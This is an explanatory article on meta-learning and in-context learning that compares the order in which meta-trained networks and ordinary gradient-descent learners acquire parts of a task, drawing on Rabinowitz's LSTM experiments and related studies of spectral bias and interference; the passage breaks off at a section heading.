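# How the learning dynamics of meta-learned systems differ from ordinary learning, and what follows for interpretation

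## What is a meta-learned system, and what does it mean for it to learn?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning that builds systems able to learn a new task of some general kind from a small amount of data. Researchers have worked on the idea since around 1990, but it became widely known only with large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text. If you type a few English words into such a model, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. The model was not trained on that particular list, and none of its stored numbers change while it answers.

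Neural networks usually learn by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. After thousands or millions of steps, the weights hold a solution to the task. A network that learns one task this way is an ordinary learner.

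A meta-learner involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The slow process, the outer loop, is gradient descent again, but over a long series of short episodes, each with its own task, such as predicting the flips of a different coin or fitting a different straight line. Because the task keeps changing, the outer loop lowers the loss by finding weights that let the network use the first observations of an episode to predict the later ones better. Storing a single answer would not lower the loss for long. The fast process, the inner loop, is the network's use of those first observations within an episode. It changes only the network's activations, the temporary values computed from its input, and leaves the weights fixed.

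Gradient descent in the outer loop builds the inner loop, but the inner loop need not behave like gradient descent. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, points out that the inner loop can have a different learning rate, a different updating procedure, and inductive biases (leanings towards some solutions over others) that the outer loop lacks.

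### How a network with fixed weights can learn

It may sound odd to say that a network learns when its weights never move. The notation of Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, makes the claim precise. They describe a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from each step to the next, with two functions:

$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

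$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $s_t$ is the state, a list of activations. The function $g$ turns the old state and the new input into a new state, and $f$ turns them into an output. Both functions depend on the weights, which are the same at every step. With a fixed starting state $s_0$, $f$ and $g$ define a state machine, a device whose response to an input depends on the state left by earlier inputs. Mikulik and colleagues note that one can regard this machine as an online learning algorithm, which takes in its data one item at a time.

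Ordinary training has the same form. A step of gradient descent is $w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L_t(w_{t-1})$, where $w$ is the weights, $L_t$ is the loss on the latest examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights are a running record of the data so far, the update rule combines the old record with new data, and predictions depend on the record. In a meta-learner, the activations are the record and $g$ is the rule. A programmer chose gradient descent, whereas the outer loop found $g$, which can be almost anything the network can compute.

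Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the algorithms that train networks by changing weights. They demonstrated this by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, into one with fixed weights. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, later presented a method for designing such networks. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and signals circulating in the network's loops store the knowledge.

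Coin flips show the whole arrangement in miniature, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use them as an example. At the start of each episode someone draws a coin whose probability of landing heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The network receives the flips one by one and must give the probability that the next one is heads. Suppose that $h$ of the first $t$ flips were heads. A bias of $\theta$ would produce that sequence with probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{t-h}$. Since all biases were equally likely beforehand, the best prediction is the average of $\theta$ weighted by that expression, which works out as

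$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}$$

The order of the flips does not affect the prediction, so the state needs to hold only two numbers, the counts of heads and tails. The function $g$ adds one to the matching count, and $f$ computes the fraction. The predicted probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after a first head and 3/4 after a second, and falls to 3/5 if the third flip is tails. After 7 heads in 10 flips, it is (7+1)/(10+2), or about 0.67.

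The weights hold the counting procedure and a prior, which is the set of probabilities that the learner in effect assigns to the possible coins before the first flip. They don't hold the bias of this particular coin. When the next episode brings another coin, the state goes back to its starting value and the same weights are used again. The prior explains why the prediction is 0.67 rather than the observed frequency of 0.70, because a uniform spread of biases has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. Changing only the outer loop's tasks, so that most coins were close to fair and the prior was equivalent to having seen ten heads and ten tails, would have led to a prediction of 17/30, or 0.57, from the same ten flips.

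Gradient descent finds this solution, or one very close to it. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a recurrent design with gates that control what the state keeps) and found that it reproduced the counting machine. A trained network may still store more than the counts, because training does not reward it for storing as little as possible. Mikulik and colleagues, who included coin flips among 14 tasks, found the outputs of trained networks virtually indistinguishable from ideal ones, but suspect that a network may reach different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, even though the counts are the same.

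*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows formally that memory is necessary for this. After ten heads in a row, the counting rule gives heads a probability of 11/12, while a network that received only the latest flip could do no better than 2/3. Memory is not sufficient, however. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that even an untrained recurrent network tends to reach a different state for each input history, and so already contains a complete, though not compact, record of the flips. Its outputs make no sensible use of that record until the outer loop has trained the network.

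### In-context learning

Most current language models are transformers, which fit the two equations even though they have no compact state that they rewrite at each step. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) sets out the comparison. For every token (a word or piece of a word), fixed weight matrices produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The state is the collection of all keys and values so far, and each update adds the newest pair. To compute an output, the network performs an operation called attention, in which it compares the current query with every stored key, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. Only the state changes during this process, and it grows with the length of the input, whereas the state of a recurrent network keeps a constant size.

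For the coin, this means that a transformer can keep all ten flips and count them only when it has to predict. If heads has the value 1 and tails 0, attention spread evenly over the flips returns 0.70, the fraction of heads. Adding two permanent entries, one heads and one tails, would change the result to 8/12. The prompt, the text that a user supplies, is thus the data set of the inner loop.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, named this process in-context learning. It described the process as the inner loop of meta-learning, with the training of the model on a huge body of text as the outer loop. The paper plotted GPT-3's accuracy against the number of worked examples in the prompt and obtained learning curves without updating the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly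 from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. GPT-3 was trained without a separate meta-learning procedure. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) says that in-context learning reduces meta-learning to ordinary supervised training on sequences, and that the inner procedure exists only implicitly in the trained weights.

In-weight learning, by contrast, is whatever pretraining or fine-tuning (later training on a narrower set of examples) has stored in the weights. It persists from one prompt to the next, while the results of in-context learning disappear with the context. The two can conflict, as in a test from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024). The prompt states that an invented person, Cxx1h, lives in the invented city of Kjheergg, then asks where Cxx1h lives. The original model answered Kjheergg, but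 after fine-tuning it answered Kxxh, a city the prompt does not mention. With some other names, the fine-tuned model still followed the prompt, so neither source always determines the answer.

The distinction between weights and activations depends partly on how we describe the computation. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered weights in one layer. The altered weights are only a way to describe the context's effect. The stored weights don't change, so each new prompt starts from the same ones.

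It is debatable whether any of this should be called "learning". Brown and colleagues left the question open, and said that their terms covered both learning a new task from scratch and recognising one from training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed models whose pretraining data mix many hidden tasks, and concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. The coin example suggests that there is no sharp boundary between the two. If the outer loop had contained just two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, then 7 heads in 10 flips would favour the second by 256 to 1, and the best prediction would be almost exactly 0.80, so the system would be recognising a coin from training. If every bias is possible, the same kind of inference estimates an unknown quantity, which statisticians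 would call learning. In both cases behaviour on the task improves with data from the task, so we can ask in what order the improvement comes.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term much more broadly, for any sequence in which earlier context helps with later predictions. By this definition, a model that works out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" is already doing a simple kind of in-context learning. Following an instruction or playing a role also counts. The paper notes that most theoretical work has focused on the narrow case, where the context consists of example inputs with their outputs. The narrow case is well suited to studying the order in which a system learns, because the experimenter knows exactly what there is to learn and can measure how much of each part the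 system has acquired.

### Other kinds of meta-learning

Some meta-learners do change weights in the inner loop. In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, the outer loop searches for a good set of starting weights, and the inner loop takes a few ordinary gradient steps from them using a new task's handful of examples. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the loss after those steps. In practice, the starting weights may already contain most of what the network needs, leaving the inner loop little to do. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) froze every layer of a MAML-trained image classifier except the last during adaptation. On five-class tasks, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one labelled picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

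Another family is learned optimisers, in which the outer loop trains the update rule that changes a network's weights, replacing plain gradient descent. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes a related approach in which the outer loop sets, among other things, a separate learning rate for each connection. Metric-based methods learn to represent inputs so that a new item can take the label of the examples closest to it.

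*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as mapping the context $c$ to adapted parameters $\theta(c)$, then predicting with $f(x; \theta(c))$. This formula does not specify how a system's predictions change as the context grows. Most of the evidence on that concerns networks with memory (recurrent networks and transformers), beginning with the LSTMs that Rabinowitz (2019) compared with ordinary learners in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*. It is much less clear how far the findings apply to MAML or to learned optimisers.

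### Why the path of learning matters

Researchers usually compare learning systems by how much data they need and how well they perform in the end. Within the range of tasks they were built for, meta-learners need far less data than ordinary learners, but only after an outer loop that takes a great deal of computation. Neither measure describes the learning trajectory, which is the sequence of input-output functions a system computes from the first example to the last. The current weights determine the function at each point in an ordinary learner, and the current state determines it in a meta-learner. Two systems can start and finish with the same functions but pass through quite different ones in between.

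A loss curve may not show the difference. Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave and a fast wave of equal height. A learner that has captured the slow wave perfectly and none of the fast one has the same mean squared error as a learner that has captured both at about 29% of their true height. A user who needs only the broad trend would be much better off with the first learner, because the second has the right shape but understates everything.

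Rabinowitz argues that the order of learning matters because people often use systems that have not finished learning. Computing power and time run out before training reaches the best possible solution, and on a complex task nobody can tell exactly how far away that solution is. The system's errors at that stage depend on what it learned first, so the order of learning helps in judging whether the system is safe to use. This applies especially to in-context learning, where the inner loop stops when the examples in the prompt run out, which may be after only three.

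The order in which a system learns things also matters to its teacher, who has to guess what it has learned so far when choosing examples or correcting it. Rabinowitz suggests that people who expect a machine to learn in the same order as a person are likely to guess wrong and choose the wrong lesson next.

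## In what order does an ordinary network learn?

Rabinowitz compared meta-learners with ordinary learners on three kinds of task: linear regression, fitting a curve, and choosing actions for reward. Earlier researchers had already described how ordinary learners proceed on each. In all three, ordinary learners tend to learn the parts of the task one after another, which we can call staggered learning, though the reasons differ from task to task.

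### Strong modes before weak ones

Take a task with two inputs and two outputs, where $y_1 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$. The four coefficients form a matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of independent parts, or modes, $W = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top$. Each mode has an input pattern $v_k$, an output pattern $u_k$ and a strength $s_k$ (the singular value), and the input $v_k$ produces the output $s_k u_k$. In this task, one mode responds to what the two inputs have in common and has strength 3, so (1, 1) produces (3, 3). The other responds to the difference between the inputs and has strength 1, so (1, −1) produces (1, −1). Every input is a mixture of these two patterns, so the two modes describe the whole task.

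In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how a deep linear network learns such a task. Such a network has several layers of weights but none of the nonlinear operations that normally sit between them. A single matrix could compute anything the network can, but *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that the extra layers dramatically change the course of learning.

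In a network with two layers of weights, the strength $a$ that the network has given to a mode so far is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Gradient descent changes each of these in proportion to the other. While both are close to zero, changing either one barely affects the output, so both grow slowly. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when $a$ reaches the true strength $s$. If the two weights start out equal, the growth law is

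$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Early on, $s - a$ is almost the same as $s$, and $a$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$. Strong modes therefore pull away from weak ones. Integrating the law gives the time that a mode needs to get from $a_0$ to $a_f$:

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{a_f(s-a_0)}{a_0(s-a_f)}$$

Suppose that both modes of the example start at $a_0 = 0.01$. The mode with strength 3 reaches 80% of its final value, or 2.4, after about 1.18τ, while the mode with strength 1 reaches 0.8 at 2.99τ. At 1.18τ, the weaker mode has reached only about 10% of its final value, and the network computes roughly $y_1 = 1.25x_1 + 1.15x_2$ and $y_2 = 1.15x_1 + 1.25x_2$. It responds to the sum of the inputs and makes almost no distinction between them. Starting from smaller weights lengthens the delay. With $a_0 = 0.0001$, the two times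 become 1.95τ and 5.30τ.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the weights start small, and that the modes do not compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree of categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, even though they did not exactly meet the last assumption. A nonlinear (tanh) network did too, although Saxe and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the problem.

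*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar pattern in OpenFold, a large practical network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. OpenFold seems to learn the spatial dimensions one at a time. Early in training, its predictions were close to the best possible flattened versions of its final ones. It is unclear which theory of learning order, if any, explains this.

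### Slow waves before fast ones

Most networks are not linear, and for them it is often more useful to break a target function into sine waves of different frequencies. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a curve that was the sum of ten waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, a tendency they named spectral bias. In a second version of the experiment, the height of the waves rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, and the network still fitted the slow ones first. The order therefore did not follow the size of the components, unlike in a deep linear network.

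The usual explanation starts from the fact that all training examples share the same weights. A gradient step that corrects the output for one example also shifts the outputs for others, mostly for similar ones. The network's kernel is a table $H$ that records, for each pair of examples, how strongly a step on one moves the output for the other. In a very wide network each weight moves so little during training that $H$ hardly changes. If $e_t$ is the list of errors on all the examples after $t$ steps, and $\eta$ is the step size, then

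$$e_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,e_t$$

The eigendirections of the kernel are patterns of error that shrink at each step without changing shape, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps, the fraction of the original error left along direction $i$ is $(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$, which is close to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for data spread evenly around a circle. The eigendirections are then sine waves, and the eigenvalue for a wave of frequency $k$ falls roughly as $1/k^2$, so learning time grows as $k^2$. Suppose each step removes 10% of the error at frequency 4. The same step removes only about 0.8% at frequency 14, so after 22 steps 10% of the error remains at frequency 4 and 84% at frequency 14. Intuitively, neighbouring points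 on a slow wave need nearly the same correction, so a step that corrects one also helps correct the other. On a fast wave they often need opposite corrections, which largely cancel out. The formula also explains why the height of a wave made no difference in Rahaman and colleagues' network, since a taller wave starts with more error but loses the same fraction of it at each step.

When Basri and colleagues timed real networks, including one with ten hidden layers, learning time grew roughly with the square of frequency, with measured exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. The square law predicts individual runs less reliably. In one demonstration, a network fitted a wave of frequency 4 within 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 to add one of frequency 14, far more than the 12-fold increase the law predicts. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang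 and colleagues (2019) proved that in two-layer networks each eigendirection converges at its own rate, and that low-frequency components also need fewer examples and a narrower network. Both analyses assume that the weights stay close to their starting values, and Basri and colleagues left open how well that assumption describes large practical systems.

The bias also appears in larger networks. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found it in image classifiers, including VGG16, a well-known deep network. "Frequency" here means how abruptly the network's output changes as the pixel values change, not the fine detail in the picture. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the bias in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network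 learning methods* (2025) reports it for optimisers other than plain gradient descent, such as L-BFGS.

Xu and colleagues also solved the same differential equation with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a classical technique that improves a numerical solution by repeated small corrections. The network got the slow components right first, while the Jacobi method started with the fast ones. So the order depends on the method used, not just on the problem.

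Because of spectral bias, stopping training early can limit how much rapidly varying noise a network learns. Rahaman and colleagues added such noise, in the form of a wave, to the target values for images of handwritten digits. The network's error on the clean targets fell early in training, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. Stopping when the error was lowest would have left a network that had learned the digits and little of the noise.

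### One context at a time

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It tries actions and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely, so its current behaviour determines what data it will learn from next. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this can force an agent to learn one thing at a time even when it practises everything in parallel.

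Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions. We can picture a red light that calls for the left button and a green light that calls for the right one. A correct press earns a reward of 1, and a wrong press earns nothing. The agent's network has one adjustable number for each light and a third, shared number that favours one button whichever light is on. Each success at the green light pushes the shared number towards the right button. The agent then presses the left button less often at the red light, so it earns fewer rewards there and has less to learn from.

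Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of a correct press at red and at green, and write $p = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $q = J_2(1-J_2)$. On average, learning follows

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = p(2p-q), \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = q(2q-p)$$

If the agent starts with $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.3$, the rates are about −0.003 and +0.069, so it gets slightly worse at the red light and improves at the green one. Once it has mastered the green light, $q$ is close to zero and $J_1$ stops falling. $J_1$ then grows at a rate of $2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$, which is tiny when $J_1$ is small, so the learning curve stays flat for a long time before it rises again.

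The long plateaus require both the shared number and data that depend on the agent's behaviour. They largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each context its own parameters. Although the two contexts still pulled the shared number in opposite directions when the network learned from the correct answers, the plateaus disappeared there too, because the network could learn from those answers however badly it was doing. With eight contexts and eight actions, the agent typically learned roughly three contexts together and then most of the others one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

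It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Schaul and colleagues suspect that it explains some plateaus in Atari games, where one score depends on several skills, but they note that many complex reinforcement learning tasks show no plateaus at all. Their equations also resemble those for deep linear networks, but they treat the connection as speculative, partly because it is unclear whether learning one singular mode ever undoes progress on another.

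### Simple patterns or frequent ones?

Networks tend to use simple statistics of their training data before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) named this tendency distributional simplicity bias. An image classifier first uses the average image of each class, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later relationships among three or more pixels. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), researchers edited images of one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the edited images as members of the second class.

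Two papers from 2026 extend the pattern. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* reports that image classifiers learn to use amplitudes (how much of each ripple pattern an image contains) before phases (where the ripples lie). *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* finds a distributional simplicity bias in networks that generate images by removing noise.

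For text, the simplest statistic is how common each word is, followed by the frequencies of two-word sequences (bigrams) and then of longer sequences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared these statistics with the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The predictions first resembled single-word frequencies, then bigram frequencies, and so on up to sequences of five words. The match with shorter sequences declined as the match with longer ones improved. The order was the same in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and in transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

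Errors that a network learns early may be permanent. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) suggests that a model may never learn a grammatical distinction correctly if bigram statistics strongly favor the wrong form while the model still behaves like a bigram model. The paper offers this hypothesis to explain errors that persisted through training, and the evidence comes from one family of grammar tests.

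Biderman and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. Networks may learn whatever patterns occur most often in their data, and patterns with a simple description may happen to be more common, either in nature or because of how we collect data. If so, the tendency to learn simple patterns first would reflect the data more than the learning process.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer some of the best evidence on the order of learning in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, because they changed the training data. They trained small language models to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger, and checked at each stage what best predicted the models' answers. At first the models chose the country mentioned more often in their training text. Later they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question, and finally they compared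 the actual sizes. When Chan and colleagues rebalanced the text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase became much weaker and the models learned the real comparison sooner.

The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency best predicted the model's answers in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so the model was not showing partial knowledge of the answer. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past the position phase on country size. Chan and colleagues could not alter OLMo-2's training data, and in the smaller models whose data they did alter, rebalancing the countries may also have changed the topics of the text.

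The order depends on how complex a task is as well as how common it is. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows that a network may learn a rare task before a more common one if the common one is more complex. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) likewise finds that the feature a network relies on depends on how complex the feature is, how well it predicts the answer, and how much data there is. In Rahaman and colleagues' second experiment, too, the network fitted the slow waves first, even though the fast ones made up most of the target.

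## Do meta-trained networks learn in the same order?

On each of the three kinds of task, Rabinowitz tracked how much of each part the ordinary learners and meta-learners had learned at every stage. The ordinary learners learned the parts at staggered times, as expected. The meta-learners, all LSTMs, learned the parts of a regression task at almost the same pace. On the reward task, they avoided most of the long delays between learning one context and the next.

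### Copying and probing

To compare the two systems, an experimenter must find out what function each one computes partway through learning. With an ordinary learner, the experimenter can pause training and record the outputs for a range of inputs without changing the weights. A meta-learner is harder to examine because any input can change its state, so a test input would become part of the episode and could affect later answers.

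Rabinowitz avoided this problem by copying the network's state. After the outer loop has finished, the experimenter freezes the weights and runs the network through the first $t-1$ examples of a new task, then copies the resulting state many times, gives each copy a different input (a probe), and records its prediction. Because the copies share the same history, their predictions all come from the function that the meta-learner computes at step $t$. Repeating this at every step gives the learning trajectory.

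For linear regression, Rabinowitz used 100 probes at each step and calculated the matrix $\hat{W}_t$ that best reproduced the predictions. The next step is to compare this matrix with the true one, mode by mode:

$$\hat{s}_{k,t} = u_k^\top \hat{W}_t v_k, \qquad q_k(t) = \frac{\hat{s}_{k,t}}{s_k}$$

Here $v_k$, $u_k$ and $s_k$ are the input pattern, output pattern and strength of mode $k$ in the true task. The first formula measures how much of the output pattern the fitted matrix produces when given the input pattern. The second divides this by the true strength, so $q_k$ is 0 for a mode the network has not begun to learn and 1 for a mode it has learned completely. The same formulas work for an ordinary linear network, whose matrix is the product of its layers.

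The earlier example, with modes of strength 3 and 1, shows what the measure can detect. Suppose that the probes of two networks gave these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.15 \\ 1.15 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.32 & 0.66 \\ 0.66 & 1.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix is the intermediate stage of the ordinary learner described earlier, with 80% of the strong mode and 10% of the weak one. The right matrix has strengths of 1.98 and 0.66, or 66% of each mode. Their squared errors are almost identical, at about 1.17 and 1.16, so we again could not distinguish them by loss alone.

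### Strong and weak modes

The linear tasks had two inputs and two outputs in one version and five of each in another, with a little noise in the answers. The ordinary learner was a two-layer linear network trained on one matrix. The meta-learner was an LSTM with 64 cells. Each episode of its outer loop used a new random matrix and lasted 20 steps. At each step, the LSTM received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, then predicted the answer to the new input. The outer loop minimised the average squared error over the episode. It ran for 80 million episodes, or 1.6 billion examples, while an ordinary learner trained on 400,000 examples of its single two-dimensional task.

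Rabinowitz then counted the steps each system needed to bring $q_k$ above a threshold such as 0.8. When a mode was 50 times weaker, the ordinary learner took about 9 times as long to learn it, and the meta-learner took 1.05 times as long. The meta-learner also needed roughly a thousand times fewer steps overall, but a much faster learner could still have learned the modes in the same order as the ordinary one.

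An ordinary learner's steps are weight updates and a meta-learner's are observations, so their learning times may not be comparable. Rabinowitz also plotted progress on each mode against the loss, which removes time from the comparison. On a five-dimensional task, the ordinary learner learned the strongest modes first as its loss fell, while the meta-learner improved on all five together.

These results are averages over 100 matrices with the same strengths but different orientations, and over ten separately trained LSTMs. In a single episode, the meta-learner can still learn more about one mode than another from a particular example. With two inputs, the first example shows how the task responds along only one direction, which may lie near the input pattern of either the strong mode or the weak mode. Concurrent learning therefore means that the meta-learner has no systematic preference for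 strong modes. The result also applies only to strengths that were common in the outer loop, as the LSTMs increasingly underestimated modes that were stronger than that.

### Slow and fast waves

For the second task, Rabinowitz used curves that were sums of five waves of equal height:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \sin(2\pi k x + \phi_k)$$

The phases $\phi_k$, which determine where each wave starts, were random. The ordinary learner, a six-layer network, trained on one curve. The meta-learner, again an LSTM with 64 cells, received 40 points from a new curve in every episode. At each step, copies of the LSTM received 40 evenly spaced probes, and a Fourier transform split the predicted curve into waves. A wave counted as fully learned only when both its height and its phase were right.

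The ordinary learner took 6.4 times as long to learn the fastest wave as the slowest, while the meta-learner took 1.5 times as long. Part of the meta-learner's delay came from an unfinished outer loop. The outer loop had learned to handle slow waves before fast ones, and when Rabinowitz stopped it after 800 million episodes, the LSTMs still did not reach the full height of the fast waves by the end of an episode. Measuring progress against the height they did reach lowers the factor to 1.2. The results were much the same when wave heights also varied randomly between episodes.

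The size of the gap between the two kinds of learner probably depends on which ordinary learner is used. The square law Basri and colleagues derived would have predicted a 25-fold delay for the fastest wave, well above the 6.4-fold delay Rabinowitz measured.

Ordinary networks may learn fast waves late partly because only finely tuned weights can produce them, and gradient descent takes a long time to find such weights. Rahaman and colleagues found evidence for this when they disturbed the weights of trained networks, which damaged the fast waves in the learned function much more than the slow ones. A meta-learner does not search for weights by gradient descent during an episode.

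### Five contexts and five actions

The reward task extended the red and green light example to five contexts, each with five possible actions. The correct action earned a reward 80% of the time, and a wrong action earned one 20% of the time. The ordinary learner was a small network with the kind of shared parameters that Schaul and colleagues had identified as a source of interference.

In the meta-learner's outer loop, each episode assigned every context a new, independently chosen correct action, so success in one context gave no information about another. The LSTM received its previous action and reward along with the current context. An episode lasted 100 steps (125 according to the paper's appendix), so each of the five contexts came up about 20 times. To see what the LSTM had learned, Rabinowitz copied it at each step, presented the copies with every context, and recorded the probability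 they gave to the correct action in each.

Rabinowitz ranked the contexts by how soon each system learned them. The ordinary learner took about 400 times as long to learn the fifth context as the first. For the meta-learner, the ratio was 4.3.

Ranking contexts in this way would produce some delay even without interference, because random rewards and a random order of contexts make some contexts quicker to learn than others. A better baseline uses a separate network for each context. With this baseline, the ratio fell to about 2 for the ordinary learner and to 3.9 for the meta-learner, so interference accounts for nearly all of the ordinary learner's delay and very little of the meta-learner's.

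### Ruling out the architecture and the optimiser

In the regression experiments, the ordinary learners were feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, while the meta-learners were recurrent, so the order of learning may have differed because of the architecture. To check, Rabinowitz trained the same kind of LSTM on episodes of the same form, but with the same target matrix in every episode. Gradient descent could then store the solution in the LSTM's weights, which made it an ordinary learner. It learned the strong modes first. In a similar control, an LSTM trained on a single curve learned the slow waves first.

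These controls are the most informative part of the study because they hold the architecture constant. The LSTMs trained on a different task in every episode learned concurrently, while those trained on the same task every time learned in stages.

The choice of optimiser did not explain the difference either. Rabinowitz repeated the linear experiments with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The ordinary learner took longer on tasks with larger matrices, but within each task it still learned the strongest mode first. Meta-learners trained with Adam behaved much like those trained with plain gradient descent. An ordinary learner with nonlinear layers also learned the modes at different times.

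The study is nevertheless narrow. All the meta-learners were small LSTMs, each trained on only one of three kinds of artificial task, and Rabinowitz did not know whether the result would extend to tasks with hierarchical or hidden structure, or to realistic problems. The training tasks were also unusually balanced. The random matrices favoured no direction, and each of the five waves had the same height or the same range of heights. An ideal Bayesian learner with this balanced prior also learns all the parts at the same time. The experiments therefore do not show what a meta-learner would do if some parts of a task had been more common than others during training.

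### Transformers with chosen training tasks

Direct replications of this work in newer architectures are hard to find. In the closest test, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) examined whether transformers are biased toward low-frequency waves when they learn a curve in context. They trained 12-layer transformers, similar in design to the language model GPT-2, on curves made of waves with frequencies from 1 to 10. The waves' heights were random, with the same spread at every frequency. After giving a transformer $k$ points from a new curve, they applied a Fourier transform to its predictions over a range of inputs, much as Rabinowitz had done with copies of an LSTM.

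After two points, the predicted curve contained all ten frequencies at similar strengths. After 21 points from a curve with no frequencies above 4, the prediction contained almost nothing above 4. A curve in this family has 21 unknown numbers (a constant, plus the heights of a sine and a cosine wave at each of ten frequencies), so 21 exact points are just enough to determine it. The transformers did not prefer slow waves at any stage, even though their training had begun with the slowest wave alone and added another frequency every 2,000 steps.

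Panwar and colleagues then trained transformers on tasks that favoured low frequencies. They mixed ten families of curves in equal proportions. The first family contained only frequency 1, the second contained frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10, so frequency 1 appeared in all ten families and frequency 10 in just one. The transformers were clearly biased towards low frequencies when the prompt was short, and found the right frequencies once they had enough points. When the training tasks favoured high frequencies instead, the transformers were biased towards high frequencies.

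A meta-learner can therefore learn low frequencies first, high frequencies first, or both together, depending on its training tasks. The order is much less flexible in ordinary networks, which Rahaman and colleagues found learn low frequencies first even when the high frequencies have larger amplitudes.

The comparison with the LSTM experiments is inexact because Panwar and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency appeared in a prediction, whether or not its phase was right, and did not count the examples needed to learn each wave. Their study therefore has no equivalent of the 1.5-fold delay that Rabinowitz found. Their frequency plots also use only ten curves for each setting.

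### A practical system that starts with slow waves

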